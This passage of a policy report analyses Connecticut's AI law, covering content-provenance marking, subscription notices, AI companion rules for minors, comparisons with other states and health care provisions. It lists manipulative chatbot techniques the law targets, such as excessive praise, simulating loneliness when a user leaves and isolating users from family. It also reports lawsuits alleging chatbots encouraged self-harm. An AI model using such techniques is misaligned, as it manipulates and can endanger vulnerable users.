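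Providers' origin data does not have to include information that could identify a person, or reveal trade secrets or confidential details of a system's design. The data can therefore show which system made a satirical picture without revealing who asked for it.

### Marking, not detection

Section 15 does not require companies to offer detection software, which examines a file and estimates whether AI made it, even if the file contains no mark. It also does not require them to recognize content from other companies' systems. People often describe this part of the Act as "content detection", which is misleading for these reasons.

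File 338, the committee's April draft, came closer to a detection rule. It would have required developers of any size to ensure that outputs were "marked and detectable as synthetic digital content" by the time other consumers first saw them. Consumers had to be able to detect the marking, but developers did not have to supply a tool for doing so. The draft exempted text-only content and content that was unlikely to mislead a reasonable person. It also exempted anything published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. That exemption might have covered AI-made footage in a news report, which viewers would have good reason to want marked.

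The Senate replaced these provisions with the present rule, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the amended bill. The Senate also made the starting date a year earlier. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, still says the duty starts on October 1, 2027, perhaps because the draft used that date.

Section 15 does not require a provider to supply a tool for checking the data. But the data must allow "a consumer" to assess where the content came from, so the provider probably needs a format that ordinary people can check, using its own tool or somebody else's.

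### How the named standard works

Section 15 names one method of protecting provenance data, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, notes that it is an industry standard, not a government or international one. The Act refers to "the relevant standard" without specifying a version, so the coalition can change the standard's technical content without the legislature's approval.

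The standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. For an AI-made image, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The image generator writes a set of statements about the file, such as which software made it and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and includes it in the record. This ties the record to that file.
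3. It signs the record with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A person who wants to check the image opens it in a verification tool, which recalculates the hash and checks the signature and the certificate.

If someone alters the image without updating the record, the two hashes will differ and the tool will report a problem. Compatible editing software can add its own signed record of each change.

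The signature makes tampering easy to notice but does little to prevent someone from removing the manifest. A screenshot copies what is on the screen into a new file without the manifest. Re-encoding a file or uploading it to most websites also strips the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent." An image without one may be an ordinary photograph or an AI-made image that lost its manifest when somebody copied it.

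Forgery is also possible. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a person can strip the manifest, alter the image and sign it again, or paste the standard's logo onto a picture that has no manifest. Even a genuine manifest shows only the file's history, so a photograph of a staged event can carry a valid signature from the camera.

A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in the pixels or sound itself and that software can later look for. Because the pattern is part of the content, it survives most processing and withstands more changes than a manifest does. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends using both, with the watermark pointing to the full record, so that a platform may be able to recover a manifest that someone has stripped. Watermarks count as provenance data under the Act, whose definition includes data "embedded into digital content".

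Section 15 does not make clear whether a provider complies by using only the C2PA standard. The section lists the standard among the reasonable methods of making the data hard to remove, so a provider could argue that using it is enough. But anyone can remove C2PA data in seconds by taking a screenshot. The Attorney General could reply that watermarks are also reasonable, since Google, OpenAI and Runway already use them. Against large providers, the Attorney General's argument is stronger, because the section requires reasonable "methods" and does not limit them to the one it names.

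### Tests of what happens on social media

Origin data help the public only if people can see them. Most people see AI-made images on social media, where the platform decides whether to keep the data and whether to display a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) review earlier tests of these practices and add their own in *Drowning in AI Slop*.

Platforms labeled little AI content themselves in 2025. That June, the research group AI Forensics examined top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. About half of the AI-made posts on TikTok and fewer than a quarter of those on Instagram had a label or an AI hashtag. The users who posted the content had added most of the labels. In an August study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents, the group found that TikTok had labeled only 1% of the posts.

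Two tests in 2026 measured automatic labeling more directly, by uploading AI-made files and checking whether a label appeared. The publication Indicator used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI. On September 21, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 files from empty accounts, with only the videos going to YouTube, and checked them after 24 hours.

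| Platform | Labeled in Indicator's test | Labeled in the September test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In total, the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The higher rates suggest progress, but the tools and files were different, so the improvement on Instagram may be smaller than it looks. Some labels were also less useful than others because Instagram and YouTube show them only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

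Few of the failures were due to missing data, since 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of AI. OpenAI's files had metadata, a C2PA manifest and a watermark, and Instagram and X labeled them, but TikTok and YouTube did not. All four platforms labeled Google's Gemini files.

When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original provenance data were gone. The signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can read had generally survived, which supports the case for watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own provenance data to the files it had labeled.

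Platforms labeled ordinary posts less often than the test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts by searching for subjects such as war, floods and politics, along with terms related to AI, and examined 500 of them by hand. Only 33% of the posts they identified as deepfakes had a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. It is hard to tell by eye whether AI made a video, so that percentage is less reliable than the upload test results. The audit was also designed around European Union law, and the platforms may treat American users differently.

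These results suggest that section 15 will change little by itself. Ten days before it took effect, nearly all the files in the test already contained the kind of data it requires. The problem lay with the platforms, and the Act does not require them to keep the data or show a label. The legislature instead required the state's AI working group to propose a law on platforms' duties.

Labeling only some AI content can also mislead people. Some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels on AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. A Connecticut resident who knows that the law requires provenance data might assume an unmarked video is real, even though it could be an AI-made video that came from a small service or lost its data before reaching them.

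### California's stricter law

The idea that Connecticut requires detection probably comes from California's AI Transparency Act, passed as Senate Bill 942 in 2024. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the law's central requirement as a free "AI detection tool" that lets users check whether the provider's own system made or altered a file. Legislators postponed the law's effective date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

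California rewrote the law less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes Senate Bill 1000, enacted on September 30 and effective immediately. The bill removed the threshold of one million users, dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label, and renamed the detection tool a "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name for software that reads a provider's marks. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*, which compares the laws of four states, appeared before these changes and lists the threshold and the visible label.

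| | Connecticut, section 15 | California, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over one million monthly users | Any that the public in California can use |
| When providers must embed data | When commercially and technically reasonable | When technically feasible |
| Required information | Enough for a consumer to assess whether the system made or altered the content | Provider, system and version, date and time, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
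| Resistance to removal | "Difficult" to remove, using reasonable methods | Permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove |
| Free verification tool | No | Yes |
| Duties of large platforms | None | From January 1, 2027 |
| Duties of camera makers | None | From January 1, 2028 |

California also has a rule for companies that license a model and disable its marking. Once a provider knows that a licensee has done this, it has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. Connecticut has no comparable rule because it excludes business-to-business licensing.

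The most important difference between California's law and Connecticut's is that California's also covers platforms. From January, large platforms must detect provenance data that follow a recognized standard, show users what the data reveal and let them inspect the data, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). California's rules for camera makers start in January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Davis Polk reports that Utah has similar duties for platforms and camera makers, while Washington, like Connecticut, regulates only AI providers.

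Connecticut residents may benefit from California's law anyway, because a platform may find it simpler to display the same labels nationwide. The European Union has also required machine-readable marks since August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. A company that complies with both the California and EU rules will usually satisfy section 15 too.

Section 15 would matter more if California weakened its law or a company decided to mark content only where the law required it. Connecticut's Attorney General could then bring a case without relying on another state. An investigator can easily check for the data by generating an image and opening it in a free verification tool. Proving that the data are too easy to remove would be harder, because the company could argue that a stronger method was too expensive.

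### What AI subscribers must learn before they pay

The subscription rule concerns AI plans that combine a monthly fee with limits on use. Companies often change these limits when they release a new model or run short of computing capacity. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) explains that Connecticut now treats the limits as part of the bargain with the customer, rather than as technical details on a help page.

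Before selling a subscription, the company must give the consumer a written notice of its key terms, with enough information for a reasonable person to decide whether to buy it. According to PYMNTS, which draws on an analysis by the law firm Covington, the notice must cover:

- limits on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), on creating and altering images, and on transcription;
- whether the company may restrict access, remove features, or reduce their quantity or quality during the subscription.

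The original section 1 had the same general requirements but did not mention tokens, images or transcription, so these details presumably come from the replacement. Section 1 also covered limits a company may impose because of the consumer's conduct, such as suspending an account for breaking the rules.

At renewal, section 1 would have required notice of any new or changed limit or discretion for the coming term. The replacement also requires notices at renewal. Under both versions, the consumer must accept the terms in writing, which could disrupt automatic renewals. If a company changes a limit and the customer ignores the email, the company has no written acceptance of the new terms and arguably cannot charge the card. If nothing has changed, the company could argue that the original acceptance still counts.

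According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis, the April draft would have had the Commissioner of Consumer Protection set the form of the subscriber notice and adopt regulations. The draft did not require written acceptance or disclosure of the company's discretion to reduce the service. Section 1 of the enacted law added both requirements and dropped the regulations, so companies must decide for themselves how much detail is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine still advised companies to watch for regulations.

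### An example: a $20 plan with a lower message cap

Suppose a Connecticut resident pays $20 a month for a chatbot plan that allows 200 messages a day. Ten days into the month, the company cuts the cap to 100.

The company has probably complied if the notice gave the original cap and disclosed that the company could lower it at any time. Section 1 as enacted does not require the company to send a new notice when it lowers the cap, give a partial refund or offer a right to cancel, and it does not limit the size of the cut.

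If the company's terms of service let it lower the cap but the notice omitted this, the company broke the rule when it charged the subscriber. The Attorney General could act even if the subscriber never read the notice. If the terms promised 200 messages for the whole month and gave the company no right to lower the cap, the notice was accurate, but the subscriber would have an ordinary claim for breach of contract over the cut. Few people would sue over part of a $20 fee.

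The cut might not appear in the renewal notice either. Section 1 required notice of limits that applied in the previous term and "have been modified for the renewal term". The company could argue that the cap had not changed for the renewal, because it was already 100 when the first month ended and remained 100 in the second. The text does not rule out this argument, but a court should reject it if the replacement retains the wording, because the notice is meant to tell subscribers how the new term differs from what they bought.

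Annual subscribers face more risk, since the company could lower the cap in the second month and they might not receive another notice for ten months. The rule covers only paid subscriptions, not free plans.

The rule will help people compare plans, especially if companies state their caps as numbers. It will help less when companies later change their plans, because they can reserve the right to do so in a single sentence, and every company has a reason to include one. It is unconfirmed whether the Attorney General had taken any action over subscription notices or provenance data by early December 2026.

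## AI companions: rules for all users and for minors, from January 2027

From January 1, 2027, sections 4 to 6 of the Act regulate AI companions, chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Section 5 protects everyone in Connecticut who uses one for personal purposes, and section 6 adds rules for users under 18. The rules apply to small startups as well as large companies because, according to Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation*, the Act has none of the size thresholds in the state's data privacy law.

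### Which products count as companions

The main tests, human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship, concern what a product can do, so a chatbot can qualify even if the company never advertised it as a companion. The Connecticut General Assembly then excluded seven categories:

- chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research, education, financial services or care in a facility, if the company does not market them to consumers as companions;
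- chatbots in video games that can discuss only the game;
- stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to create emotional attachment;
- school tools that support specific parts of the curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship;
- health care tools without human-like features that are not designed to meet social or emotional needs;
- narrow tools for one topic or function, unless their main function is to discuss mental health;
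- companies that supply a model to another business, to the extent that they do not alone decide how the public uses it.

An app that lets people create a virtual boyfriend who remembers their conversations is clearly a companion. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably is too, because it responds in a human-like way and, with memory turned on, can bring up something a user mentioned weeks earlier. People use it for far more than the purposes in the first exclusion, and it is not a narrow tool. Its developer could argue that remembering facts about someone is not a relationship, a word the Act does not define. That argument is stronger for a version that forgets each conversation. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that the similar definitions in California and Washington may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship.

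The rules can cover some game characters and not others. Suppose a fantasy game has an innkeeper that uses a language model to talk with players. The rules do not apply if the innkeeper can discuss only the game. If a player can tell it about trouble at school and get a sympathetic answer, the exclusion for games no longer applies, and the innkeeper is a companion if it can also sustain a relationship.

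A smart speaker that plays music and sets timers is exempt, but not if it also follows up the next day on worries its owner mentioned. The exemption covers only stand-alone devices, so it never applies to the same assistant in a phone app.

Many companion apps run on a model that the app's maker rents from a larger AI company. The app's maker is then the operator, and the larger company is exempt for that app, though it remains the operator of its own public chatbot. A supplier loses the exemption only if it "solely" determines the use, the interface or the setting, so it can help design the app and still be exempt. The Act therefore places the duties on the app's maker, which may know less than the supplier about why the model behaves as it does. It can filter the model's output or change suppliers, but it often cannot retrain the model.

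### Duties toward every user

Under section 5, an operator needs a protocol for users who express a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The protocol must include at least these steps:

1. The companion uses evidence-based methods to detect messages that clearly indicate such a risk, and to avoid encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.
2. When it detects such a message, it refers the user to mental health evaluation and treatment resources, including the 988 suicide prevention line.
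3. If the user expresses such a risk again, it refers the user to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practices.

The operator must also post the protocol prominently on its website. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Act does not define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", so operators may not know which detection tools are good enough. The word "clearly" limits the duty, because people in distress often only hint at what they are thinking.

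The protocol only has to detect, refer and avoid encouragement. The companion can continue the conversation, and the operator does not have to contact a parent or ask a person to review the conversation. If a user writes that he will attack a classmate tomorrow, the companion must refer him to mental health resources, but section 5 does not require the operator to warn the police or the classmate.

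Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, especially when someone asks. The section has no exception for role-play, so a character in an interactive story that insists it is a human doctor could create a legal problem for the operator, even if the user wrote the character that way.

A separate rule requires the operator to tell users they are talking to an AI companion, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. The operator can keep a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a written or spoken notice at the start of the user's first interaction in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

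Suppose a 15-year-old and an adult both start talking to a companion at 6 p.m., their first conversation that day, and stop at 10 p.m. An operator that uses timed notices could follow this schedule:

| Time | 15-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | First notice | First notice |
| 7 p.m. | Reminder | None |
| 8 p.m. | Reminder | None |
| 9 p.m. | Reminder | Reminder |
| 10 p.m. | Reminder if she continues | None |

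The Act does not specify how long a pause must last to end a "continuous" interaction. If the operator restarts the clock after every pause, a teenager who puts her phone down for five minutes after every 50 minutes of use would get the notice at 6 p.m. and no reminders all evening. Operators could avoid this by counting total time.

The hourly rule also applies to any user who "is younger than eighteen", even if the operator does not know the user's age. An operator that mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and reminds her every three hours has broken section 5 as written. The simplest solution is to show a permanent notice or remind all users hourly. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the hourly interval could become the default.

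These notices are easy to provide, but they address only one of the problems with companions. A user who knows that a companion is software can still become dependent on it.

### What operators must prevent for users under 18

Section 6 is more ambitious because it deals with how a companion treats its user. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from:

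- encouraging the user toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, physical violence, disordered eating or the unlawful use of alcohol or drugs;
- offering mental health services, unless the companion is designed for this and meets several conditions;
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a licensed mental health professional or an appropriate adult;
- encouraging the user to harm others;
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction with the user;
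- using manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction;
- optimizing the user's engagement in a way that disregards any of the rules above.

The Act lists eight manipulative techniques:

1. prompting or reminding the user to turn to the companion for emotional support or companionship;
2. praising the user excessively;
3. mimicking a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond;
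4. simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut back or delete the account;
5. producing output designed to isolate the user from family or friends, make the user rely only on the companion for emotional support, or create similar inappropriate dependence;
6. encouraging the user to keep information from parents or other trusted adults;
7. discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user return often;
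8. soliciting gifts or purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Some of these techniques are easy to recognize. A companion that tells a 14-year-old "I'll be so lonely if you go" when she says good night is using the fourth. Excessive praise is harder to identify, because encouragement that suits a discouraged student could be too much for someone else.

The Attorney General may also have to prove intent, since the rule covers techniques "intended to extend interaction". Software has no legal intent, so the question is presumably what the operator intended. A company could argue that its model learned to flatter people during training without anyone planning it. Internal documents would then be important evidence. The Attorney General's case would be strong if they showed that the company had tested two versions of a companion and released the more flattering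 one because teenagers used it for longer.

Operators must also give minors and their parents or guardians tools to manage screen time and account settings. The Act sets no default time limit for companions and does not require parental consent.

### The "ban" on sexual chatbots

IBTimes UK described the bill in a headline as banning "AI sex chatbots for minors". The Connecticut Attorney General was almost as categorical in September, saying that companies offering chatbots to children "cannot allow" those chatbots to have romantic or sexual interactions with children.

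The enacted rule is narrower. An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must have measures, at or above industry standards, to prevent romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction. Adults may still use sexual chatbots. An operator with adequate measures does not break the rule just because a teenager gets around them. Providing a companion to a known minor with no measures in place does break it, even if no romantic or sexual interaction occurs.

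Suppose a 16-year-old persuades a general chatbot, after an hour of trying, to write a love scene between the two of them. To prove a violation of section 6, the Attorney General would have to show that the operator's safeguards were below industry standards, whereas under a flat ban the operator would have broken the law regardless of its safeguards.

This flexibility is of little use to an app designed for romance, which would have nothing to offer minors if it blocked romance. In practice, such an app would have to turn away users it has reason to believe are under 18.

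Sections 4 to 6 do not identify the industry standards or give an agency the power to set them. If most companies used weak filters, an operator might be able to comply with a weak filter too. The standard will probably rise as operators adapt to stricter laws in other states, particularly if they use the same safeguards nationwide.

### How operators decide who is a minor

The Act does not require operators of AI companions to check users' ages, but the phrase "has reason to believe" makes it risky to ignore evidence that a user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks operators may have to consider contextual signals as well as what they know directly. For example, a user who asks for help with ninth-grade homework and complains about her bedtime has given the operator a reason to believe she is a minor.

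An operator has a defense to the rules on harmful behavior if, before providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was at least 18. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes a version that protected an operator only if it had "reasonably determined" that the user was an adult, which suggests some kind of inquiry. Under the enacted wording, an operator might try to rely on a birth date the user typed in.

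Evidence of a user's age can also change. Suppose a 15-year-old boy enters a false birth date that makes him appear to be 19, and a week later mentions his tenth-grade teacher. The operator had a reason to believe he was an adult before he first used the companion, so it could argue that the defense still applies. The Attorney General could reply that the operator provides the companion again each time the boy logs in, and that it now knows about the teacher. A court should prefer the Attorney General's argument, because otherwise one false date would let an operator ignore everything it learned afterward.

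Operators can comply by applying the minors' safeguards to everyone, estimating ages from how people use the service, or asking for proof of age. Applying the safeguards to everyone is the simplest choice for a homework helper, but a company that sells romantic companions to adults will probably want some form of age check. An operator that avoids learning anything about its users' ages may have no duties under section 6, but it could still violate the hourly notice rule in section 5.

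### The evidence on teenagers and companions

A 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. James Steyer, the group's chief executive, said in a statement published by the New York State Senate that three in four teenagers use companions. The 72% figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is a poor guide to how many might become dependent.

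The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote in its analysis of a bill on chatbots and children that the full effects of turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown, especially for children. It added that many studies and reports describe the chatbots as addictive and call for further research.

The industry also supports its claims about benefits more with plausible examples than with measured results. CCIA (2026), the technology trade group that opposed Connecticut's bill, told New York legislators that broad limits on emotional expression and personalization would eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing tools and special education software that motivates students through emotional engagement.

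Lawsuits have provided the most detailed accounts of harm. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). His parents sued OpenAI. Early in 2026, Google and the companion company Character.AI settled several suits over minors' use of chatbots, some involving deaths (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

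These cases are good evidence that dangerous conversations happen and that companies' safeguards have failed to stop some of them, but they cannot show how often this happens. Character.AI and Google settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths in those cases.

Even so, the suicide protocol is easy to justify, since a referral takes almost no effort and might save a life. The restrictions on praise and emotional support need better evidence. A friendly chatbot could help one lonely teenager and keep another from making friends, and Connecticut's rules restrict it in both cases.

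### Is Connecticut's law the strictest?

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion laws by mid-2026, though it named only eleven. DLA Piper suggested in May that Connecticut's law might be the most restrictive in the country and could effectively ban chatbots for minors.

That assessment was based on an earlier draft, which barred minors' access to any companion that was foreseeably "capable of" the listed behavior. Almost any language model can write something romantic, so the draft could have excluded minors from nearly every chatbot. The final Act requires safeguards instead.

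The table compares the Act with four other states' laws. It relies mainly on Gluck's chart and on Morrison Foerster (2026). California's column shows its first AI companion law, Senate Bill 243, before the changes described below.

| | Connecticut | California | New York | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025; new rules for minors, January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
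| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If it could pass for human | If it could pass for human | Always | Always | If it could pass for human |
| Reminders for adults | Every 3 hours | None required | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | None required |
| Reminders for minors | Every hour | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Every hour | Every 3 hours |
| When the rules for minors apply | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Operator knows | Unless an age check shows the user is an adult | Operator knows, or chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe |
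| Private suits | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Washington's notice rules are stricter than Connecticut's because they apply even when nobody would mistake the chatbot for a person. Washington operators must also publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. California and Oregon require yearly reports with similar figures, while Connecticut requires operators to publish only their crisis protocol. A Connecticut operator could therefore publish a protocol that looks impressive but almost never detects a user in crisis, and the public would have no figures showing that it fails.

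Oregon's protocol must provide for additional intervention if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, and Washington's covers eating disorders. MultiState lists only Connecticut and Rhode Island as extending their protocols to harm to others or imminent violence.

Private lawsuits are another difference. An account published by Mondaq reports that people harmed in Washington can seek up to three times their actual damages, with the increase capped at $25,000. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Oregon offers statutory damages, which are fixed sums available without proof of the size of a loss. Gluck's summary instead attributes statutory damages to California and Washington.

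New York has two laws. The first requires a suicide and self-harm protocol and regular notices for all users, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that only the Attorney General can enforce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as Connecticut's companion rules.

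The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the second law, covers generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not they can sustain a relationship. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for minors. With minors, a chatbot may not present its output as a personal opinion, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It also may not use personal matters that a minor told it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. For example, if a 16-year-old says she is nervous about an exam, a chatbot in New York cannot ask her the next day how it went, while one in Connecticut can unless the question is one of the listed techniques.

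New York operators must also confirm that a user is an adult before offering any of these features, and the user's word is not enough. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation, while the maximum for a willful violation of CUTPA is $5,000. Steyer called the New York bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Common Sense Media helped develop the bill, so his praise is not neutral, but the comparison with Connecticut supports it.

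California's Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces the state's existing rules for minors. From July 1, 2027, the text published by CalMatters (2026) requires operators to assess each new companion's risks to children. The default settings, which parents can change, limit a child's use of a companion to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and, in most cases, memory of earlier conversations. Larger operators will need independent audits by 2029. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, though claims for emotional harm require serious distress.

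Lecher reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the text lets operators respond to a credible and imminent threat by either notifying a linked parent account or giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Connecticut does not require either step.

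California's Senate Bill 1119 deletes the rules for minors in Senate Bill 243, and most of the new rules for minors begin only in July 2027. California may therefore have fewer protections for minors than Connecticut during the first half of 2027, but its law will be considerably more demanding after that.

Connecticut's law is not the strictest, even on the day it takes effect. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend more fairly placed the state among those with the most aggressive rules on companions, although newer laws in New York and California have made that description less accurate.

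### Free speech

Opponents of chatbot laws argue that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment generally prevents states from restricting because of its content. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the companies accountable for the harm their products cause.

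Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia continue her lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). That decision does little to resolve the constitutional issue, because people can be liable for defamation even though their statements are plainly speech. The issue has also come up in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow told the federal court that the First Amendment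 does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A ruling on social media may help Connecticut more. In August 2026, a federal judge in California again refused to block that state's limits on algorithmic feeds for children, finding that algorithms which predict what will interest users are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). But a court could treat companions differently, because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while a companion produces the words itself.

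Courts usually allow states to require short factual disclosures, so the notices and published protocol in Connecticut's law are fairly safe from First Amendment challenges. The limits on praise and on invitations to return are more vulnerable because they restrict otherwise lawful speech based on its content. The state can argue that these limits apply only to minors and only when an operator is trying to prolong use. The legislature removed a clause about putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy", which DLA Piper had warned could lead to First Amendment challenges and claims of political bias.

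Teenagers have their own interest in receiving information. CCIA argued that New York should protect only children under 13, and warned that strict rules could push minors toward foreign or underground companions. This objection is weaker against Connecticut's rules, which do not bar 16-year-olds from using chatbots. But sections 4 to 6 do not define "sexually explicit interaction" or "disordered eating", so an operator worried about penalties might block a teenager's questions about contraception or recovery from an eating disorder. Operators can reduce this risk by distinguishing factual answers from role-play and encouragement.

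### Privacy and age checks

Protecting minors can require companies to learn more about all their users. The Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would make adults go through age checks too. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, it also argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

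New York's final law reduces the loss of privacy from age checks but does not eliminate it. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must also delete the age data after the check.

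The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts New York's approach with Connecticut's "knows or has reason to believe" standard. That standard lets most adults use a companion without showing identification. But an operator that estimates ages from conversations may have to analyze some of the most private things its users write, and sections 4 to 6 do not limit how it uses or stores those estimates. Connecticut could have adopted New York's deletion rule without also requiring every operator to check ages.

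## Health care: what the law covers and what it leaves out

The Act has no general rules for AI in diagnosis, treatment or health insurance. It does not require anyone to tell patients when a hospital uses software to read X-rays or an insurer uses it to review claims. Senator Maroney's 2024 bill would have covered decisions about medical care and insurance, but the sponsors dropped that approach for 2026.

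Health care appears in the Act mainly as an exception. In *Connecticut Enacts the AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (2026), the law firm Garfunkel Wild tells clients about a competition for health care AI and "important carve outs" from the chatbot rules. The one strict rule concerns AI companions that offer mental health services to minors. Some other parts of the Act also affect health care. For example, hospitals that screen job applicants with software will have to follow the employment rules, and the Act has limited state agencies' use of AI in public benefits since October 2026.

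### Health provisions in the earlier drafts

Later versions of the bill dropped an Office of Health Strategy program that would have given researchers patients' data to test AI systems. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the April version, the data would have come through the statewide health information exchange, known as Connie.

The Connecticut Hospital Association objected in *SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) that health care providers must contribute data to Connie, and that the state might use those data without patients' consent. It also argued that removing names is not enough, because someone could identify patients by combining the records with commercial or social media data. This risk is serious, since a rare diagnosis, a small town and an admission date may together point to one person. The legislature also abolished the Office of Health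 Strategy that year, according to *2026 Acts Affecting Health Professions and Institutions* (Orlando and Dube, 2026).

The association also feared that the draft rules on marking AI-made content would cover radiology images and clinical reports, so it asked for a medical exemption. The final Act doesn't include one, but hospitals hardly need it because section 15 covers only widely used public systems.

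### Mental health services for minors

Among the safeguards that section 6 requires for minors are measures to prevent a companion from offering mental health services. The Connecticut General Assembly made an exception for a companion that meets all of these conditions:

- it is designed to deliver mental health services;
- its developers use clinical best practices and have established clear lines of accountability for any harm it causes;
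- the user and the user's treating mental health professional can easily find out what it does, what its limits are and what its privacy policies say;
- it states clearly at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed mental health professional;
- nobody markets or designates it as a substitute for one.

Earlier versions were much stricter. The bill's first version allowed such services only under the direct supervision of a licensed health care provider. The April 2 version required "robust, independent, and peer-reviewed" clinical trial data showing that the companion was safe and effective for specific conditions and groups of people. A licensed professional also had to assess the young user, make the companion part of a treatment plan and supervise its use. Maroney's first amendment kept these requirements (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). His second amendment replaced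 the trial data requirement with "clinical best practices" and removed the requirement for a supervising professional (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

The Act does not define "clinical best practices," so the developer first decides whether its methods qualify, and the Attorney General can challenge that decision.

### A therapy app and a general chatbot

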